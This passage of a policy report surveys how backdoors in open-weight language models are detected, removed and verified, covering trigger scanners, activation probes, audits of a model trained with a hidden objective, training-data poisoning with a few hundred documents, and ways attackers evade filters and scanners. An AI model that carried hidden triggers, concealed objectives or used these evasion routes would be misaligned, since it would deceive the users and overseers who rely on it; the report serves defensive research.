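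The programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, dated January 2026, concludes that traditional detection methods are infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible inputs and newer triggers are too subtle. The programme did not evaluate reasoning models, agents or models with more than about seven billion weights.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger inversion on larger models in *ToxScreen*. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Three methods used gradients, which show how changing each token in a prompt would affect the chance of the bad output. None of the three recovered a planted trigger, but they did find jailbreaks, which are strings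 that made the model misbehave but had nothing to do with the backdoor.

A cruder method did better. The team added each of about 24,000 tokens to around 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates. Their result shows that a trigger often stands out once someone tries it, but a real tester would have to think of it first. This hardly matters for a one-token trigger, because trying every token in a 100,000-token vocabulary on 150 prompts takes 15 million short runs. For a three-token trigger, the same search would take 1.5 × 10¹⁷ runs.

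False alarms were common on models that were easy to jailbreak. In one of the team's altered copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a typical random token got past the model's refusals 53% of the time. In an altered copy of Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, but being easy to jailbreak is weak evidence of a backdoor. DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of the harmful requests in Cisco's jailbreaking test, and poor safety training is enough to explain that result.

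The team could separate most jailbreaks from planted triggers by looking inside the model. They calculated M = ∂²B/∂θ∂x, where B is the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, θ its weights and x the prompt. M measures how much a small change in the prompt alters the weights' influence on refusal. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so M becomes much smaller when the trigger is present. Most jailbreak tokens left M above 80% of its normal size, so discarding every candidate above that threshold removed most of the false alarms and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

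Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to reconstruct than fixed strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues knew what the bad behaviour was and used the model's internals to look for its trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Such triggers may also be less precise, which helps the tester. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, and found that phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama could also activate the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. A tester who tried the names of a few well-known American politicians would probably have found it.

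### Scanning for signs of a backdoor

TrojAI's other main method was weight analysis, which looks for unusual statistical patterns in the weights. It is fast because it doesn't require running the model, but it works best on small models and with a set of reference models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation, and nobody has a reference set of clean and backdoored models the size of Kimi K2.5.

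The programme's scores also depended heavily on which backdoors the testers chose. Its standard measure, the AUC, is the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 round on language models, the four best detectors all scored 1.0, but every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely and at worst fell to about chance. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker triggers typically lowered the score by less than 0.05. Twelve models is a small sample, but it shows that a detector can score perfectly on reliable triggers and still do poorly on less reliable ones.

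Eleven days after the date of the TrojAI report, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that greatly reduces the number of triggers to try. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner needs only the model files and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, with no message after it, and lets the model write. It repeats this with 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
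2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It places short sections of the recurring text, up to ten tokens long, before ordinary prompts. It then scores each section on three signs of a trigger: the model processes the section almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes unusually predictable, and the answer differs from the normal one.
4. It tests the ten highest-scoring candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour sharply.

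The team tested models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

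Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single vertical bar from the planted trigger activated it. A scanner therefore doesn't always have to find one exact sequence among 10¹⁵.

The final step is less general than the others. The team used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, based on a program that finds security flaws. A backdoor that left clauses out of contract summaries would need a different measure, so someone would first have to think of that behaviour.

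The first step can also fail if the model has not memorised its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model that its researchers had trained. Two earlier scanners did worse on Microsoft's models than in their own published tests, so Microsoft's scanner may also do worse when other teams try it on new backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence, and warns that it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output and may miss other kinds.

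### Reading the model's activations

Activations are the lists of numbers that a model calculates in each layer as it processes a prompt. A probe is a small program that checks them for a particular pattern. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activations h by a learned number from a list w, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total, w·h, is above a threshold.

Researchers have used probes to detect when models like those in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 99%. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this worked even when the examples used to build the probes did not contain the trigger. The paper cautions that the result might not hold for other model families or for backdoors planted in other ways.

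This kind of probe can raise an alarm only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking one before purchase. The threshold is also hard to set. If a probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary requests, it would raise 800 false alarms a day on an assistant that handles 80,000 requests daily, as Airbnb's does. An agency can't work out from an AUC of 99% how many false alarms it would get at a useful threshold.

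Activation matching can check a model for hidden behaviour before it is used, even if the trigger is unknown. Researchers train a second model, which they assume is clean, to produce the same activations as the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the second model does not learn the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and look for the ones on which the models' activations differ most.

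The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts and scored each ranking by how close the groups related to the hidden behaviour came to the top, with 1 as a perfect score. The ranking for a copy of the simpler sleeper agent scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. For one model with a planted jailbreak, the ranking scored 0.91, against 0.31 for a random order. The method also worked on Qwen2.5, a model that Alibaba had released. For political censorship, the better of two versions of the method scored 0.54, against 0.16 for a random order.

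The method produces a list of subjects to investigate, so someone still has to read the prompts at the top and work out what they have in common. The researchers had also added a few groups related to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. They do not report how often the method would raise suspicion about a clean model.

### Audits by teams of researchers

In an audit exercise, researchers deliberately alter a model and ask other teams to find out what is wrong with it. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic. They trained a model to write answers that its automated scoring systems would rate highly, even when this made the answers worse. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what to look for.

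Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. All three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. This supports the case for access to the weights, but the training data also helped, and Chinese developers do not publish theirs. The hidden objective also affected answers to ordinary questions, so a team was more likely to come across it than a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger.

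The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What the tester needs | What researchers tested it on | What it found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, in Hughes and colleagues | Weights, and the behaviour to look for | Backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights | None of the planted triggers | Found jailbreaks instead |
| Trying single tokens, in Hughes and colleagues | The ability to run the model, the behaviour to look for, and a list that includes the trigger | 28 combinations of model and backdoor | Trigger ranked first in 14 | Many on models that were easy to jailbreak |
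| Best detectors in the TrojAI language-model round | Weights, and sample models for building the detector | Clean and backdoored models | AUC of 1.0 for strong triggers, but about chance at worst for weaker ones | Included in the AUC |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Model files | 47 backdoored and 13 clean models, up to 14 billion weights | 41 of the 47 | None in 13 |
| Activation probes | Weights, sample prompts, and a trigger in the input | Sleeper-agent models | AUC above 99% | Depend on the threshold |
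| Activation matching | Weights, and a second model assumed to be clean | Planted backdoors and censorship in released models | Ranked related prompts well above chance | No rate reported |
| Audit by Marks and colleagues | Weights, training data and expert time | One altered model | Three of four teams succeeded | No clean model for comparison |

### What the undetectability theorem proves

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, for some kinds of model, no practical scanner could find every backdoor.

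They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. For every efficient test D, the difference

|Pr[D flags the backdoored model] − Pr[D flags the honest model]|

must be negligible. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. A test that would take longer than the age of the universe might still find the backdoor.

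The paper contains two main results, which give the tester different access:

- **Access to inputs and outputs only.** An attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does. A tester could not find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers gave different answers. Someone who could inspect the model itself might still notice the backdoor.
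- **Access to the weights and training data.** The backdoor can remain undetectable even here, but the proof covers only much simpler models. In one kind, based on random Fourier features, the first layer consists of random numbers and training sets only the last layer. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard, which is related to the lattice problems behind some modern encryption. The paper gives a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer of random features, which assumes that finding a certain faint pattern in random-looking data is hard (the sparse PCA problem).

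The second result does not cover a language model like Kimi, because training adjusts all of the model's many layers. It also assumes that the attacker controls the random choices made during training. A dishonest developer could do this, but someone who posts poisoned web pages could not. The theorem proves only that someone can build an undetectable backdoor in certain models, and many backdoors are detectable, as Microsoft's scanner showed. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that a better scanner will eventually be able to clear every model, but the theorem is no reason to stop scanning.

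Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan later studied how to remove a backdoor without finding it, with Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). In a simplified example, the correct answers follow a rule f for which f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), and the user wants f(x) but fears that x contains a trigger. The user picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question looks random by itself, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. The user can repeat this with other values of r and take the most common answer.

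This works even if the backdoor is undetectable, and the user doesn't need the weights. But the correct answers must at least approximately follow a suitable mathematical rule. The paper covers linear rules, polynomials and some functions with a few strong frequency components. Nobody knows a rule that would let a ministry reconstruct the summary of a contract from summaries of random texts. The TrojAI report cites work by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that it may be practical to reduce the harm from backdoors without detecting them perfectly, but this is still unproven for language models.

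### Removing a backdoor by further training

An agency that can't find a backdoor could try to remove it by training the model further, but results so far are mixed. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* and the agent backdoor built by Hu and colleagues could survive later training, while further training removed most of the company preference that Graf and colleagues planted.

A more targeted method, latent adversarial training, has been better at removing hidden behaviours when the trigger is unknown, at least in the models researchers tested. The trainer disturbs the model's activations in ways that provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. The trainer doesn't have to find the words that would cause the same disturbance, but still has to know which behaviour to provoke. The method is therefore more useful against a familiar danger, such as insecure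 code, than against an unexpected one.

Hughes and colleagues tried removing parts of their models instead. When they removed half of the attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the text, the success rate of backdoors that disabled refusals fell from 21% to about 10%. The models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that made answers hostile, removing parts damaged the model's general abilities about as much as it weakened the backdoor.

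One likely reason is that a backdoor can share parts of the model with ordinary skills. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models with 1 to 24 billion weights that switched language in response to a trigger. The attention heads that processed the trigger overlapped with those that normally determine the output language, scoring between 0.18 and 0.43 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets). Removing the heads that processed the trigger would also risk damaging the model's normal use of language.

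Even when the trigger is known, the internal features that best identify it may not be the right ones to change. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, but these features did not necessarily control the behaviour. Suppressing other features could stop the response.

The TrojAI report concludes that completely removing a hidden behaviour is still an unsolved problem. The program's teams could reduce the threat but could not be certain that a treated model was clean.

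An agency would find it even harder to tell whether the extra training had removed a backdoor. Researchers who planted one can test the model with the trigger afterwards, but an agency doesn't know the trigger, or even whether there is one. If its tests found no backdoor before the training, finding none afterwards is almost no evidence that the training removed one.

An agent treated to remove a backdoor may also still recognise the trigger after it has stopped carrying out the attack. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to check for this. Researchers trained agents to respond to triggers such as the user's location being Reykjavik. The agents first wrote a phrase showing that they had recognised the trigger, then carried out the attack. If a treated agent still writes the phrase but no longer attacks, an ordinary measure of successful attacks would count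 it as clean even though it still recognises the trigger.

An agency could run its own check by planting a harmless backdoor before the extra training and testing it afterwards. If the backdoor still worked, the training was probably too weak. If it had disappeared, the agency would have some evidence that the training had also removed similar backdoors, but little evidence about any planted in a different way.

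Further training can also activate a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' backdoor began to work only after clean training had taught the model to act as an agent. The agency would therefore have to repeat its security and accuracy tests on the new weights. Zingg and colleagues write that there is no simple, robust way to repair a language model, and that a reliable repair would probably require retraining it. Few organisations could afford to retrain a model of Kimi's size, and those that could would need their own training data.

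### What a clean scan allows an agency to say

If a scan finds no backdoor, an agency can report which file it scanned, which scanner and settings it used, what kinds of backdoor the scanner can detect, and how often the scanner detected them in tests. With Microsoft's scanner, for example, the agency could report that it had looked for short, fixed triggers and found none, but it could not conclude that the model has no backdoor.

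A clean result is more reassuring for some kinds of backdoor than for others. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor and the scanner never raises a false alarm. If it detects 88% of backdoors, as in the fixed-sentence test, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. If it detects only 10% of the backdoors a state would plant, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 0.9%. Nobody knows the true starting probability or how well the scanner would detect a state's backdoor.

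Kimi K2.5 has about 74 times as many weights as the largest model in Microsoft's tests, so an agency scanning it could not assume the same detection rate.

A positive result tells an agency more, because it can try the reconstructed trigger and watch the model's behaviour change. But it doesn't prove sabotage. The TrojAI researchers found that clean models can develop similar weaknesses by learning false patterns from ordinary data, and these caused false alarms throughout the programme. An agency should stop using a model that writes insecure code after a certain phrase, whatever the cause, but it would need other evidence before accusing the developer.

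Customers of a closed API cannot use any of the methods that read weights or activations. Zingg and colleagues write that they can only examine the model's responses, rerun benchmarks and look for signs that the provider has substituted a different model. The first of the 2022 results is therefore especially relevant to closed services, because it shows that testing responses can fail to find a backdoor however careful the tester is.

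Scanning a model requires its weights, so outsiders can't scan closed services, whether American or Chinese. A Czech ministry can scan a downloaded Qwen model, but for OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models it has to rely on the company's own checks.

Open weights also allow many groups to examine the same model. Casper and colleagues note that the release of R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the leading ones. If one team finds a trigger, others can confirm it on their own copies, which the developer can't quietly change. An agency that keeps the exact model file it used can scan it again when better methods appear. If the agency also keeps a record of the model's work, it will know which documents and code to check if the new scan finds a backdoor.

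## Would knowing the training data settle the question?

If developers published their training data, outsiders could look for planted documents, but they still could not be sure that a model has no hidden behaviour. As few as 250 documents among many millions can create a simple backdoor. Outsiders also usually can't check whether the published data is what the developer used.

### The case for fully open models

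A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. Two of the best-known examples are OLMo, from the American non-profit Ai2, and Apertus, from two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. Their makers argue that people can inspect such a model instead of relying on the developer's description. Outsiders can search the data, trace the model's answers to documents it learned from, and repeat the training.

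Searching the training data is most useful to an organisation that fears a backdoor aimed at itself. For example, a ministry that fears biased contract summaries knows who its suppliers are. If it had the training data, it could find every document that mentions one of them and look for summaries with missing clauses. It can't do this with Qwen, whose training data is secret.

Tracing starts from something the model has written. Ai2's OLMoTrace finds training documents that contain the same wording as an answer. If a coding agent wrote a command to download a strange program, investigators could look for pages containing that command and find out who published them. But they would have to notice the command first, and a matching page would not prove that the model learned the command there.

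*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) states that someone with enough resources could follow the published recipe for OLMo or Apertus and get a similar model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Concordia AI and the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, acknowledges that outsiders need the datasets and training code, as well as the weights, to reproduce a model's training in full.

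Access to the training data also seems to have helped in the audit exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, where all three successful teams had it.

### What open data offers users and attackers

In *Can Open Be Too Open?* (October 2026), Zingg and colleagues challenged the case for full openness. They work at ETH Zurich, one of the universities behind Apertus. They reviewed existing research on attacks and defences but ran no experiments. For each part of a model (the data, the weights and the training code), they asked whether publishing it helps defenders or attackers more. They also compared language models with open-source software, where a reviewer can read the code, rebuild the program and check that the result matches the published copy bit for bit.

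Open data has some practical uses. A user can check whether questions from a well-known benchmark were in the training data. If they were, a high score on that benchmark would be much less impressive. A regulator can check whether the developer took enough care to remove hazardous material. But Zingg and colleagues think users are unlikely to find a backdoor this way, because the datasets are too large to inspect closely, even with automated tools. An attacker can also encrypt the harmful material so that the model decodes it only when the trigger appears. In some attacks, the harmful text never appears word for word in the training data.

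Attackers can use open data too:

- They can find out which languages are rare in the data, especially in the safety training, and write harmful requests in one of them. Models are often easier to jailbreak in such languages.
- If the developer also publishes its data filters, attackers can write poisoned text that gets past them the next time the developer collects web pages.
- Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the documents. An attacker who gains control of some of those pages can change them, and anyone who rebuilds the dataset will then train on the altered text.

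Publishing the data also makes lawsuits more likely, because anyone can search it for copyrighted or personal text. Some developers therefore release most of their data instead of all of it. Zingg and colleagues still count these models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, as fully transparent. That is reasonable for many purposes, but not for finding backdoors, because a developer could hide a few hundred poisoned documents in even a tiny unpublished share of its data.

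Open datasets often include text written by less open models. Much of Nemotron's post-training data for maths and coding came from other language models, and one stage of Apertus's training used answers written by a model. A model can pick up preferences from another model's text even when the text looks harmless, so inspecting published training data does not reveal everything a model might learn from it.

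Zingg and colleagues conclude that users of fully open models still have to trust the developer, and that no level of openness is best for everyone. They say two developments could make open data much more valuable: a significantly better method of scanning training data for backdoors, and secure hardware that could certify the whole training of a leading model.

Their argument works well against the idea that openness makes a model trustworthy, but it is a weaker reason for a ministry to prefer an open-weight model to a fully open one of equal quality. The ministry could run the same tests on both, and could also search the fully open model's training data.

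### Three claims that need different evidence

A developer that publishes its training data asks users to believe that the data is authentic, that it is harmless, and that the released weights came from it. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

The developer can specify exactly which data it means by publishing the files with a cryptographic hash, so that everyone examines the same copy. A list of web addresses doesn't ensure this.

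A hash is no evidence that the documents are harmless, so someone still has to search them. Even harmless documents can produce a bad model, because an attacker can influence training by choosing which documents to use and in what order.

Zingg and colleagues suggest a defence against this kind of selection. The developer would first publish a hash of a large collection of documents, then use a public source of random numbers to choose which ones to train on and in what order. An attacker who couldn't predict the choice would have to plant more poisoned documents, which would make them easier to find. But if training used half of the collection, planting about 500 would be enough to get 250 into the training data, and 500 are hardly easier to find than 250.

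A developer can also disclose genuine, harmless documents and still have trained on others. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, gives the example of a developer that trains on a private dataset first and then on the trust's data. To rule this out, a checker needs evidence about the training itself.

### Checking a record of the training

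Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check that weights came from a particular dataset without repeating all of the training. It has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer calculates a hash from all the documents and uses it as the seed for the random choices that training requires. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing a single character in one document would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't later substitute a cleaner dataset that fits the same record.
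2. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. It then gives the checker the data, the code and the checkpoints.
3. The checker tests whether each checkpoint "remembers" the text that the developer says came just before it. A model is usually a little better at predicting text that it has just trained on. For a document d and weights W, the measure is M(d, W) = (average error on text kept out of training) − (error on d). M should jump at the first checkpoint after d and then slowly fall.
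4. The checker retrains the model between a few pairs of checkpoints, especially suspicious ones, and compares the results with the developer's weights. Small differences are acceptable.

If the checker uses 1% of the documents for the memory test, the new checks take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Retraining the selected stretches takes additional computing.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on published models with up to 1 billion. It detected records that joined two separate training runs, records with invented checkpoints, and records that listed data the developer had skipped. When the researchers secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of the data between two checkpoints, retraining from the first checkpoint to the second revealed the addition.

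A backdoor might need far less than 5% of the data. In the GPT-2 test, the model trained on about 490 million tokens between checkpoints, so the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used would make up less than 0.1% of those tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates some of its own training text during training, so nobody can specify the data in advance. This is a serious gap for a product such as Composer 2, which Cursor trained heavily with reinforcement learning.

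The checker has to see all the training data and have suitable hardware. A government could perhaps arrange this with a company on its own territory, but Moonshot would have to show a foreign checker nearly everything it now keeps secret.

### Training inside secure hardware

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area designed to stop even the computer's owner from reading or altering what is inside. In attested training, the developer runs the training program there. The hardware hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The program adds hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces, and anyone can compare these with the published files. Even one extra document would change the hash of the data, so this method could in principle detect additions that the memory test would miss.

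In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind. They assume that everything on the developer's computer except the secure environment may be hostile. Users have to trust the secure environment's manufacturer, and also whoever vouches for facts that hardware can't measure, such as where a document came from. If a Chinese developer trained its model on Huawei chips, users would have to trust Huawei, so a government that distrusts Beijing would gain little.

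Zingg and colleagues point out that the hardware must also be secure against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical signs such as timing or power use. This is hard to achieve when the party suspected of cheating owns the building and the machines.

With secure hardware, the developer may not have to publish its data. Duddu and colleagues designed their system to let a developer prove facts about a confidential dataset. In principle, Alibaba could prove that a particular scanner had read every document used to train Qwen and found no poison, though this would be reassuring only if the scanner was good at detecting it. But as Zingg and colleagues point out, the public can check the whole process only if it can see the data.

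So far, researchers have shown that attested training works for small models and for fine-tuning. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to train large models inside a secure environment. In its system, the developer trains on ordinary hardware and records hashes along the way, and the secure environment later repeats selected parts of the calculation. This requires much less computation inside the secure environment, but if a random 1% of the parts are repeated, a developer that cheated in only one part has a 99% chance of passing.

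Newer hardware may help. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a secure environment that covers a processor and several linked graphics chips (GPUs) and encrypts the connections between them. *Training Witnesses* (2026) reports a system that certifies training progress. The system detected attacks on the training data of models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Kimi K2.5 has about 500 times as many weights as the largest of those models.

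Cryptographers have also developed zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a developer prove it trained a model correctly without revealing the data or relying on special hardware. These proofs are still far too slow for language models. Duddu and colleagues cite an example using logistic regression, a far simpler statistical model, in which one pass through about 262,000 records took 72 seconds.

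### Repeating the whole training run

The most direct check is to train the model again. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two to calculate the model's output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 32 billion weights and 6 trillion training tokens, about the size of Ai2's OLMo 2 32B, the total is:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations

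A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 2.9 billion seconds, or 800,000 hours. A thousand of them would finish in about 33 days. If each cost $2 an hour to rent, the bill would be $1.6 million.

That speed is realistic but not guaranteed. Donaghy and colleagues measured it on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and ordinary training software. When they connected six such machines over a slow network, the speed per chip fell by about a third, which would raise the total to about 1.2 million hours. The estimate also excludes post-training and any failed attempts.

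A government could afford to retrain the model on the published data, although few universities could. The agency that did so would no longer need the developer's weights, because it could use its own copy, knowing it came from the published data. Alternatively, it could use its copy as the clean reference model for activation matching, one of the methods for finding hidden behaviour in the original.

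Missing data is a bigger obstacle to retraining Kimi than computation. Kimi uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, so retraining it would take roughly as much arithmetic per token as in this example, but nobody outside Moonshot has the training data.

Even an honest rerun of the training will probably not produce identical weights, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits rounds 100.4 down to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice still gives 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds up to 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processing units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Each difference affects the next adjustment to the weights, and the differences build up over thousands of steps.

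A mismatch is therefore not evidence of cheating. A developer could also add a few undisclosed documents and still get a close match, because the documents' effect may be no larger than the differences between honest runs.

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn solved this problem for a small model. Their software fixes the order of every addition, uses the same rounding rules on all supported hardware, and supplies the documents in the same order each time. They used it to train Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. They report that anyone can repeat a step of the training on their own computer and get the same result, down to the last bit.

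The training had 80,957 steps. A typical step took 28 seconds on 48 H100 chips, or about 22 minutes of work for a single chip. Gensyn wants volunteers to divide the steps among themselves. They would need to coordinate, because covering every step by picking at random would take about 960,000 checks on average. Until someone has repeated a particular step, nobody can rule out that it included extra documents.

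Reproducible arithmetic made training about five times slower than with ordinary software. Partly for that reason, Gensyn trained Open-1B on only a tenth as much data as Ai2 used for the comparable OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo. Gensyn also calls its software for reproducible arithmetic "proprietary", so auditors who can't inspect it have to trust the company's account of how it works. These results are Gensyn's own and cover only pretraining.

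The table compares the methods on whether they would reveal 250 undisclosed documents.

| Method | Whom or what the user must trust | Largest test | Would it reveal the extra documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the training record, by Choi and colleagues' method | A checker who can see the data | 1 billion weights | Probably not |
| Attested training | The chip manufacturer and the security of its hardware | Small models and fine-tuning | Yes, if the secure environment holds and covers all the training |
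| Ordinary full retraining | Whoever repeats the training | Limited mainly by cost | Not reliably, because honest reruns also differ |
| Exact repetition, by Donaghy and colleagues' method | Gensyn's software and the volunteers | 1.61 billion weights | Yes, if someone repeats the steps that used them |

None of these methods shows that the published data is harmless. About two-thirds of Open-1B's data came from a large public collection of web pages, and Gensyn relied mostly on filtering by the collection's makers. If an outsider had poisoned some of those pages, every step would still pass the audit.

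### What the law and buyers can demand

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, even for models released under open-source licences. Developers of these open models are exempt from some other duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators, unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the act calls a systemic risk. The act presumes such a risk above 10²⁵ training operations, almost nine times the total in the retraining example. Zingg and colleagues warn that lighter duties could lead to less scrutiny of open models.

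Developers using the European Commission's template for the summary list the types of data, the main public datasets, and the web domains that supplied the most text. This could help explain a visible bias. If most of a model's Chinese text came from state media, for example, its answers about Taiwan would be less surprising. But the summary does not list individual documents, so a developer could truthfully name a forum as a source without anyone learning that 250 of its posts were poisoned. A developer that had planted a backdoor would also be very unlikely to disclose it.

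The U.S. House committees have proposed an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, data and software components inside an AI product. Such a list would have shown Cursor's customers in March 2026 that Composer 2 was based on Kimi K2.5. It would also make federal contractors' required inquiries more useful, since those inquiries rely on information that a company already has.

However, a vendor can list only what it knows. Cursor could have named Moonshot's weights, but not the documents Moonshot used to train them. The list would be most useful after someone had found a backdoor. If researchers published a trigger that worked on Kimi, an agency could check its lists for products to test or switch off, instead of asking every vendor and waiting for answers.

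### Identifying a derivative's base model

A vendor might leave the base model off its list, by mistake or on purpose. If the vendor's weights are available, a tester can compare them with those of well-known models. Models trained separately have largely unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned copy's weights usually stay close to the original's. A vendor could hide the connection from a simple comparison by rearranging the model's internal units, which changes the files but not the model's answers.

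For a closed product such as Composer 2, outsiders can examine only its answers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) mentions tests that use a model's behaviour to assign it to a family when there are no records of its training. A tester could send the same prompts to the product and to several possible base models, then see which one the product resembles most. Distillation can make the result ambiguous, because a model that learned from Qwen's answers may resemble Qwen without containing any of its weights. The resemblance would still be useful to know about, since hidden preferences can pass from one model to another through distillation.

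Knowing a product's base model helps a tester decide what to look for, though it does not show whether the product has a backdoor. If researchers have found a trigger in the base model, the tester can try it on the product straight away.

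## What a ban on the models can achieve and what it costs

A government can remove Chinese models from its own sensitive systems at a modest cost, because it controls the computers and signs the contracts. It has no practical way to remove them from every business in the country, and trying would cost much more.

### Why an app is easier to ban than a file

A hosted service depends on companies that a government can give orders to. Apple and Google can remove the app from their stores, banks can refuse payments to the developer, and internet providers can block its addresses. People can get around a block with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, a VPN would work for an individual or a small company, but it would still be hard to install the app or pay for the service.

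Copies of the models' weights are available on Hugging Face, on other public sites and through torrents, which let users share files without a central server. A government could order Hugging Face to delete its copies, but that would not remove the ones companies have already downloaded. Once a company has the weights, it can run the model on a disconnected network, where no regulator can see which model it is using.

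Companies also compress the model, train it on their own data or use its answers to train other models. After a few rounds of this, even an honest company may not know whether a ban covers its product. A company could try to avoid the ban by running the model through a foreign subsidiary, though identity checks at cloud providers and American export controls, which can apply abroad, would make this riskier.

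Export controls face a similar problem. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so controls work only at the right chokepoints. For a ban on use, the best chokepoints are government purchasing and the large cloud companies, which advertise the models they offer.

### Whom each measure binds

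| Measure | Who has to comply | How someone would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for official devices | Government staff | Device-management software finds the app, or network logs show visits to the website |
| Exclusion from purchasing | Government agencies | Officials check contracts and vendors' statements about their products |
| Duties on contractors | Companies that sell to the government, for that work only | The contractor finds the model in its own inquiry, or an employee reports it |
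| Compulsory disclosure | Companies that use Chinese models | An outsider identifies the model from its traffic or answers, as Fynn did with Composer 2 |
| Liability for hosts | Cloud companies that offer the models | The host's public catalogue lists the model, or a customer sues after a break-in |
| Sanctions on a developer | Companies that do business with it | Payments, exports and contracts leave records, but a free download does not |
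| General prohibition | Everyone in the country | Large hosts are easy to check, but an offline copy is almost invisible |

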